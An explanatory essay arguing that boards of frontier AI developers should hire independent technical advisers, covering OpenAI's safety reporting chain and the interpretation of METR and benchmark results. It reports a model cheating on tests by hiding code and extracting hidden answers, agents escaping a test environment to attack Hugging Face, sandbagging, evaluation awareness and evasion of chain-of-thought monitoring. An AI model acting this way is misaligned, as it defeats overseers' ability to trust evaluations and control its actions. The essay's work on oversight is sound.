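# Independent technical advisers for the boards of frontier AI developers

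## How do directors learn whether an AI model is dangerous?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these models' abilities could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through the production of a dangerous virus. In practice, the company's managers judge whether the danger is acceptable before they train a model further or release it, and a board of directors supervises them. An independent technical adviser to the board is an expert whom the directors hire themselves, so that they do not have to rely on the managers alone to explain what the safety tests found.

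A board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and oversees the company's largest decisions. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company and reports to the board. An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company beyond the board seat. Since a full board cannot follow every subject closely, it delegates some, such as audit or safety, to committees of a few directors. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists its four members at the time: Zico Kolter, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

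Independent directors serve part-time. Kolter and D'Angelo each had an organisation to run, and even Kolter, for all his expertise, does not have time to sit in on training runs or read test logs. Independent directors therefore get most of their knowledge about a model from papers and briefings that managers and their staff prepare. Many large companies reduce this dependence with internal audit, a permanent team of employees that checks how the company manages risk and reports to the board instead of to senior management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends it to AI companies, partly because it could give directors a more accurate picture of the current level of risk.

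### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields. One set of tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. It includes questions such as how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. The score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. A model that fails at the first attempt may succeed with better tools, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

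A threshold is a level of capability at which the company has promised to act. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack, meaning that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

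A safety framework is the published policy that ties thresholds to safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold needs them during development.

A safety assessment is the company's argument, based on evaluations and safeguards, that a model's risk is acceptable. For example, a company might argue that its model knows enough to help a novice make a known pathogen, but that the model refuses such requests and monitoring catches most users who get around the refusals, so the remaining chance of a disaster is small. A director can accept every fact in such an argument and still doubt its conclusion. OpenAI wants its assessments to develop into "safety cases", the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though its *Towards safety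 cases for frontier AI training* calls that standard an aspiration.

### From the test team to the board committee

OpenAI has published its procedure, so an outsider can follow a result upwards. Imagine a model close to release. The testers have decided beforehand that a score of 70 per cent on a set of biology questions will count as a sign of the High threshold, the level at which a model gives a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The model scores 66. (The numbers are invented; the steps are OpenAI's.)

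By this point, the testers have already chosen the questions, the version of the model, the tools it may use and the number of attempts. OpenAI asks for the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best tools available at the time. Only people close to the test will know how closely a team with a deadline meets that standard. Even who does the testing is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk, and had spread the work across other teams. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

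The results then go into a Capabilities Report, along with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation". This report is the first summary of the results, and whoever compiles it decides what is noteworthy. Suppose the score rose from 50 to 66 during the last week of work on the tools. A reader who sees only the final score has no reason to suspect that another week might raise it past 70.

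The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as trials by human experts or laboratory work by an outside body. OpenAI allows the group to use "holistic judgment", which is sensible because the danger does not change abruptly at 70 per cent. This judgement can also favour caution. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Either way, a verbal finding now replaces the number. If the group is satisfied that the model is below the threshold, a result of 66 per cent and a steep recent rise are reported as "did not reach High".

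If the group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the information. The group can then recommend release, request more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. The group may also seek the opinions of independent experts, but it receives these as part of its evidence, and they do not go separately to the directors.

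The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and chooses whether to accept the remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is at the end of the reporting chain. The framework gives it "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, review decisions and, if necessary, delay a release. OpenAI promised in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The directors can therefore hear from people other than the chief executive, but all of those people work under the chief executive. The framework also does not provide for the committee to receive the Capabilities Report itself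 unless the directors ask for it.

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found that under the first version of OpenAI's framework, the board needed information to act as a counterweight to the chief executive but got it from groups whose membership the chief executive controlled. If the testers saw a risk and the advisory group did not, the group could recommend doing nothing. The chief executive still makes the appointments under the 2025 version. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework again. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), keeps the same bodies but describes their roles more loosely. Decisions about a model "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

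Outside testers only slightly reduce management's control over the information. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". One of the four, Apollo Research, disclosed that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

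This filtering need not be dishonest. Directors could not read the raw output of thousands of test runs, so somebody has to condense it. But the people who condense it work for the executive who decides whether to release the model.

### False information and framed information

A manager who tells the board that the testers used the best available tools, when they did not, has given it false information. In the imaginary case, the manager's statement that "the model did not reach the High threshold in our evaluations" is true, but it favours release and leaves out how close the score came and how fast it was rising. The manager may have meant no harm, and may regard four points as a comfortable margin.

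A board needs different defences against false statements about a model's test results and true but misleading ones. Test logs or an employee can expose a lie, and the liar risks dismissal. Nobody can contradict a true statement, so to learn what it leaves out, a director has to ask how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities and how the model's score changed as they tried harder. A director from outside the field may not know to ask this.

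Managers can also fail to report a danger because they have not noticed it. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's own claim that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state's wider allegations are untested. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

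OpenAI's managers missed the attack, so they could not have warned the directors about it. The weakness behind it was easier to find. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. An expert working for the board might have asked beforehand which runs were not monitored. After the attack, OpenAI said it would take the matter to the board's committee once its own review was complete, which does not rule out an earlier private discussion.

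### What OpenAI's former directors said

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on the podcast The TED AI Show that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that an independent review had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security.

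In the spring of 2026, a federal jury in Oakland heard sworn testimony on Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the organisation's nonprofit mission. Toner testified that the board had learned of the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026), and she described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Tasha McCauley, another former director, said the board "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" that what it heard allowed it to make informed decisions (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that her concern was that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former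 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had lost a fight with Altman, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used their side's evidence to attack Altman's credibility. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal. But the case was about the charity's mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been well informed. The independent review does not fully rebut the directors either. Stokel-Walker reports that it found a breakdown in trust, and a board that cannot trust what it hears about safety has suffered such a breakdown, whatever it thinks of any one product.

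The former directors describe not being told things and being told things that were inaccurate, but none of them alleges that an evaluation was doctored. An expert who could interpret test reports would have been little use to a board that did not know ChatGPT was about to launch. But the same expert could have helped with Toner's 2024 complaint by going to check whether the safety processes existed and worked. Toner's recorded testimony also suggests that directors would have a problem even if managers were candid. She compared making AI models to alchemy, which Lopatto (2026), reporting on the trial as it happened, took to mean that no clear-cut test for safety exists. If so, somebody has to interpret the evidence for the board, and at present the company's managers and their staff do most of that work.

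Under this proposal, boards of frontier AI developers would use company money to hire their own experts in machine learning and security, who would answer to the directors rather than to management. These advisers would examine the capability evaluations and safety assessments behind a decision to train or release a model, question the staff who produced them, and explain to the directors how far the evidence supports management's claims.

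## What could an expert see in an evaluation report that a director would miss?

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before OpenAI released it. METR's best-known test sums up a model's ability in one number, the length of task the model can complete about half the time. For Sol that number was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated. METR (2026) published all three figures but did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

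A director briefed on only one of those figures would have no reason to suspect the other two existed. An expert who knew the test would ask how often the model had cheated and what the testers had done about it.

### How one test gave three results

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's "50% time horizon". METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times. It usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits a curve that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model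 can work unattended.

The curve is logistic and estimates the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours as 1 / (1 + e^(b·log₂t − a)), where a and b are fitted to the results. The chance is one half when b·log₂t equals a, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) hours. Since a/b is an exponent, a slightly flatter curve (a smaller b) gives a much longer horizon.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

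An invented example shows how much a few such runs can matter. Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of one-hour tasks, then attempts ten sixteen-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheats. Fitting the curve through these two points gives the following horizons.

| Treatment of the three cheats | Success at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10 | about 10 hours |
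| Leave them out | 4 of 7 | about 24 hours |
| Count them as successes | 7 of 10 | about 91 hours |

The 91-hour figure in this example comes from extending the curve far past the longest task tested, and the same thing happened with Sol. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, so a result of "over 270 hours" means little more than that the tasks were too easy to measure the model's limit. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that determine the far end of the curve. The resulting estimate of 71 hours has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

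METR normally counts cheats as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. This is reasonable, since the model did not do the task, but the estimate may be too low because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with software skills it did not show. Cheating did take some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. A board worried about cyberattacks would want to know about that skill, but none of the three numbers measures it.

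A manager could have given the board any of these figures in a one-line summary. It would have been accurate to write "Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours, similar to Claude Opus 4.6", a comparison with Anthropic's earlier model that Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* makes. It would also have been accurate to write "Sol's time horizon may exceed 270 hours", which Transformer describes as nearly seven working weeks. Most directors would find the first summary reassuring and the second alarming.

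Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Models cheat at very different rates, so a rule about cheating that barely affects one model's score could greatly change another's. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, rates ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

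METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An adviser would point out that the conclusion did not come from METR's own main test and that some of the evidence came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also states that Sol did not reach even the lower High threshold for self-improvement, a stronger claim that METR's post does not address. A director who heard that "METR agrees the model is below the threshold" could easily miss that METR meant only the Critical threshold.

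A model's estimated time horizon can also change without any cheating. When METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent, though the models had not changed (METR, 2026). METR's figures for how long human experts take to do the tasks are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, so directors can rely on the trend more than on any single model's figure.

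The trend in AI time horizons also needs expert interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

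### Two scores on the same day

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It tests general learning, not weapons or hacking, but the two scores show how much the test set-up can matter.

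A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the state of the game to the model, sends back the model's moves and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness used memory features that OpenAI had designed for its models, which kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories.

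Astra's 62.7 per cent came from the Standard harness at the highest reasoning effort, while its 99.9 per cent came from the Provider Adapter at a lower effort and a lower cost. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, so memory mattered far more than extra reasoning. The full table of results also shows that, in the Standard harness, Astra's score fell from 35.2 per cent with reasoning effort at "none" to 17.5 per cent at "low". An expert who saw that drop would suspect the set-up before the model.

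ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A board needs the Standard score to see how far Astra has improved on the previous model, and the higher Provider Adapter score to judge what a capable attacker could get out of Astra, because an attacker would use the best set-up available.

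OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent figure in the opening of its launch announcement, without naming the harness there. Journalists then compared it with the 7.8 per cent GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, this comparison ran widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, was still very large, but a director who read the newspapers would have overestimated the improvement in one generation.

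### What a handful of attempts can show

Tests of dangerous abilities are often expensive, so testers may run them only a few times. Suppose a model tries a step in producing a pathogen 20 times and fails every time. A manager could truthfully tell the board that the model "was unable to complete the step". But an expert would see that a model with a true success rate of 14 per cent, or about one in seven, would still have a 5 per cent chance of failing all 20 attempts, since (1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05. The test therefore can't rule out that rate at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, a malicious user who made 20 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence.

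Partial success is just as hard to interpret. If a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, its measured rate is 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 65 per cent. A true rate at either end of that range would rarely produce a result this far from it. If the company had set its threshold at 50 per cent, a briefing could present 30 per cent as comfortably below it, but the data would not support that claim because the interval extends above the threshold.

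High scores have the same uncertainty, though it usually matters less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. By the same arithmetic, the true rate could be as low as 78 per cent, which would still worry anyone who runs a network. Engadget also reports that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, solved every run it finished. An expert would ask how many runs it did not finish and why, since a run stopped by a technical fault should be treated differently from one in which the model got stuck.

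These calculations also assume that each attempt is an independent sample of the ability being tested, which isn't true of repeated attempts at one task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Twenty failures at a single task may therefore show only that the model cannot do that task. A test with 20 different tasks would show much more about the dangerous ability as a whole, but a summary that gives only the number of runs doesn't show which kind of test was used.

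### Tests that draw out too little

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* documented a clear case of weak elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on the benchmark's public games. This puzzled OpenAI's engineers, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. They examined the harness and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped older moves as the history grew. With two settings changed, the same model scored 38.3 per cent.

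OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate that score, since a low result on a famous benchmark makes its product look bad. On a test of dangerous abilities, the incentive is the opposite, because a low score makes a release easier. A team that would question a low score in mathematics may welcome one in biology, without intending to deceive anyone. An adviser could ask whether the testers had searched for missing settings as hard as they would have in a product test.

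Outside testers can also underestimate a model. AISI spent five months on its simulated network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt. AISI stressed that its results show the models' minimum abilities, and it believes their actual abilities are probably greater. A board summary that called such a result "the model's capability level" would present a minimum as an estimate of what the model can do.

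Elicitation becomes harder when a model can tell it is being tested. Such a model may behave better than it would in normal use, or deliberately do badly on a task that would reveal a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

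Testers rely on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This method is less convincing for a model that can keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. An adviser would therefore want to know when the testers last showed that their monitoring works on the model being evaluated, because success with an earlier model is weak evidence that it works on this one.

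According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the biology tests for the High threshold fell slightly, although the model was stronger in other fields. A director might take a lower score for a dangerous ability as good news. An expert would see at least three possible reasons for it: chance, more frequent refusals, or sandbagging. thezvi raises sandbagging as a general worry, not as an explanation for these scores. Refusals should appear in the transcripts, and repeating the test would reveal chance variation, but neither check would necessarily detect sandbagging.

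### Where the threshold lies

A score matters to a board mainly because it is above or below a threshold, so changing the threshold can alter the conclusion as much as changing the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific in later versions without a clear justification. Because the companies did not publish logs of their changes with reasons, it was hard for outsiders to distinguish sensible adaptation from retreat.

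This does not show that any company moved a threshold because a model had crossed it. Companies can have good reasons to revise a threshold after a result, for instance when the test proves a poor guide to real danger. But a director whose briefing cites only the current wording would miss the change, whatever the reason for it. An adviser could compare the version in force when testing began with the version management relies on, and ask who proposed each difference and when.

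Management can reinterpret a vague threshold without changing its wording. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and Stelling and colleagues note that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy is a recent example. METR worked inside the company from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read this as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

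Whether she is right depends on what counts as "dramatic" and which number is used. Anthropic's system card for its model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure on the same index was 1.9, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case any ratio to that period would exaggerate the change. Before the next evaluation, a board would have to settle on a measure and a baseline, and an adviser could help the directors write down what figure would count as crossing the threshold.

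### No evidence of danger

Briefings often report that tests "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability. The wording would be the same whether the tests were likely or unlikely to detect the ability, but a negative result is more reassuring if they were likely to. Suppose directors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has the ability, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the ability nine times out of ten, a negative result reduces the chance to about 2 per cent. If it would detect the ability only three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 15 per cent.

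METR's report on Sol describes a model that cheated, concealed misbehaviour and tried to deceive people or circumvent restrictions more often than earlier models. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these faults, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. But METR warned that it might become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to hide them. A director would naturally read the shorter list of incidents as an improvement. According to METR, a test before release cannot establish whether a model has improved or is hiding its faults, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

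METR's reassurance soon proved limited. In June, it had listed as a good sign OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models used inside the company, which had uncovered several incidents. A month later, OpenAI failed to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The incidents METR saw were evidence that the monitoring worked where OpenAI had applied it, but they could not show how much it had missed elsewhere.

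### What an adviser would ask

Even published evaluation reports leave out much of what an expert needs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, shows whether its conclusions apply more widely, or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results might mislead, and the answers increased METR's confidence. A board adviser could use a similar list, but the answers would again come from the company. The table therefore includes the evidence needed to check them, though it may not be safe to show an adviser all of it.

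| Question for management | Evidence needed to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model did you test, and what has changed since? | Dated training and test records; a fresh test if the changes are large |
| What tools, memory and number of attempts did the model have, and could an attacker do better? | The test configuration; a fresh test with a stronger set-up |
| Was the score still rising when you stopped improving the set-up? | Raw scores from every round, including early ones |
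| How many different tasks did you use, how many runs of each, and what range of true rates fits the results? | Raw counts for each task; fresh tests if the range is too wide |
| Which runs did you exclude, repeat or rescore, and what is the result under other reasonable rules? | Raw logs of all runs |
| Did the model show signs of recognising the test, and did it behave differently when it did? | Raw transcripts and reasoning; fresh tests that look more like normal use |
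| Did you change the threshold, or your reading of it, after seeing any results? | Dated versions of the policy and test plan |
| If the model had this dangerous ability, how likely is it that the test would reveal it? | A fresh test on a model already known to have the ability |
| Which members of staff disagreed with the conclusion, and why? | Internal comments and private interviews |

An adviser could answer some of these questions in a few minutes. The full report may already include the number of tasks and runs, which would let the adviser calculate the range of plausible true rates without management's help. Other questions would take longer. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, partly because several people have to review the runs in which a model may have cheated. An adviser who first learns of an evaluation a few days before release could find faults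 in the report but would rarely have time to arrange a better test.

More time and access would still leave some questions open. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence that few outsiders see. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR found no evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work, and it had little confidence in that conclusion. A board that hired equally good experts should expect similarly uncertain answers to the hardest questions.

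Experts also disagree about how test scores relate to what a model can do outside the test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. AISI, by contrast, suspects that its hacking tests understate what models can do. Both views could be right, because a model that is unreliable at office work may still be dangerous to a network it can attack many times. No adviser could reliably convert a test score into the probability of a disaster. Even if one could, the directors would still have to decide how high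 a probability to accept.

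## What has been proposed, and how does it differ from an auditor or an expert director?

Directors had trouble getting independent information long before AI. In 1972 Arthur Goldberg, a former US Supreme Court justice, called for outside directors to have their own expert staff. Melvin Eisenberg's book *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976) framed the modern idea that a board's main job is to monitor managers. Eisenberg rejected separate staff, however, because he thought it would create an inefficient adversarial relationship between the board's staff and the company's managers.

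Eisenberg's worry applies to AI companies too. Testers who expect an adviser to look for faults in their report may not write down their doubts, and the directors would then get a worse report than they would without an adviser.

### From Goldberg to AI companies

*Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019), the most developed version of the idea, argues that companies have outgrown their boards. Between 1976 and 2017, JPMorgan's revenue grew about 55-fold and its workforce rose from under 10,000 to more than 250,000, partly through mergers. Its board shrank from 24 directors to 11 or 12. During that period, the bank lost $6.2 billion on trades that it had presented as reducing risk.

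A board can't simply grow with the company. A larger board works less well, and extra committees divide the directors' knowledge. Directors who put in much more time will expect much more pay, which may make them less independent of the managers who have traditionally helped choose them.

Gilson and Gordon call today's independent directors "thinly informed". The typical board meets every two months, and management largely sets its agenda and selects what it reads. The directors' main source of information outside management is the share price, which reflects the work of outside analysts and can at least show that a strategy is failing. No market price shows that an unreleased AI model is dangerous, so an AI company's directors have even less information about safety than a bank's directors have about strategy.

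Gilson and Gordon take their remedy partly from private equity firms, which buy companies and supervise them closely. A private equity firm puts its own people on a small board that sometimes meets every week. The firm's analysts can use the company's internal information, and they and senior staff together spend thousands of hours a year on a single company.

Under Board 3.0, some directors of a listed company would get similar support. They would sit on a strategy review committee. An internal "strategic analysis office" would work for them, and they could also hire outside consultants. Term limits would reduce the risk of capture, in which overseers' judgement gradually shifts to favour the people they oversee. Gilson and Gordon accept that the office would cost money and that its questions could cause friction, so they would let each company choose whether to have one. They expect it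 to appeal most to companies whose business is complex or opaque, and they mention finance, where a failure can damage the whole economy.

That reasoning fits frontier AI developers well, but Gilson and Gordon's pay plan does not. They would pay these directors mostly in long-term shares, so that the directors gain when the company does. A safety adviser with shares would profit from a successful release, and so would have a reason to play down evidence against releasing.

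In *Outsourcing the Board*, Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson propose letting a company hire a firm to provide board services in place of individual directors. Such a firm could employ machine-learning specialists and use them at several companies. But it would also take over the directors' decisions, whereas a board adviser leaves those decisions to the directors.

In the AI literature, the closest proposal to an independent technical adviser for the board is Schuett's case for internal audit. His auditors would examine how the company manages risk, but the board would still need someone to interpret the evidence on a particular model.

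The idea has also come up in public debate about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that has the right to appoint a majority of the company's board. One critic suggested that a researcher on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, should report directly to the trustees. Ideally, the trust would employ the researcher, so that Anthropic could not fire them, and the researcher would hold no shares in the company. The critic also wanted the trust to have more full-time staff and at least one full-time trustee with expertise in the field.

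Earlier in the same debate, a defender of the trust described it as a backstop, not a day-to-day manager, and pointed out that the trustees already received the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards before a release. But if the trustees can't tell what is missing from the reports, this doesn't answer the complaint that they are uninformed. Part-time trustees without technical staff would have as much trouble spotting omissions as part-time directors would.

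Nobody appears to have published a full plan for technical advisers to the boards of AI companies. The current proposal combines Goldberg's expert staff, Gilson and Gordon's analysis office and term limits, Schuett's reporting line that bypasses management, and the suggestion about Anthropic's trust that the overseers should be the employer. Because these parts come from different sources, they leave open several choices that would determine whether an adviser is useful.

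### Choices in the design

A committee of independent directors could run the search for an adviser. If management draws up the shortlist instead, it can leave out anyone likely to be awkward, even if the directors make the final choice. A vote of the full board is only slightly better, because the chief executive usually sits on it. The committee would also need control over the adviser's dismissal, renewal and instructions. If the chief executive can decline to renew the contract, any adviser has a reason to please the chief executive, even one the directors chose freely. Narrow instructions can also produce a reassuring answer. An adviser asked only whether the model crossed the threshold in the company's tests, for example, may not say how likely it is that the tests missed something.

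**One expert or a team?** A single respected scientist is cheaper and easier to recruit, and directors may find one familiar person easier to question. But assessing a release can require knowledge of statistics, computer security, biology and the testing software, and hardly anyone is expert in all four. A full-time employee also works only about 1,800 hours a year, so the "thousands of hours" that private equity firms spend on one company would take at least two people. A small permanent team could handle the general questions and bring in a virologist, for example, when a biology result was close to a threshold. Gilson and Gordon's proposal similarly combines an office with outside consultants.

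A board could hire an adviser for a single release or keep one in a standing post. An adviser hired for one release has no ties to the staff, but doesn't know the company and often arrives too late to arrange a better test. A standing adviser could comment on the test plan before anyone knows the results, and would remember how management interpreted a threshold last time. They could also ask between releases which training runs nobody was monitoring, which matters because a model can do harm before any release decision, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But a standing adviser gets to know the staff and may start to see problems the way the staff do.

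How many errors an adviser can catch depends on whether they only read the company's reports or can also run tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's assessments wrongly clear 20 models that have a dangerous ability. In 5 of those cases, the report itself contains a warning, such as a margin of error that extends past the threshold. In the other 15, the testers failed to draw out the ability, and the report gives no sign of it. An adviser who only reads reports can catch at most 5 of the 20 errors, and would need a new test to catch any of the others.

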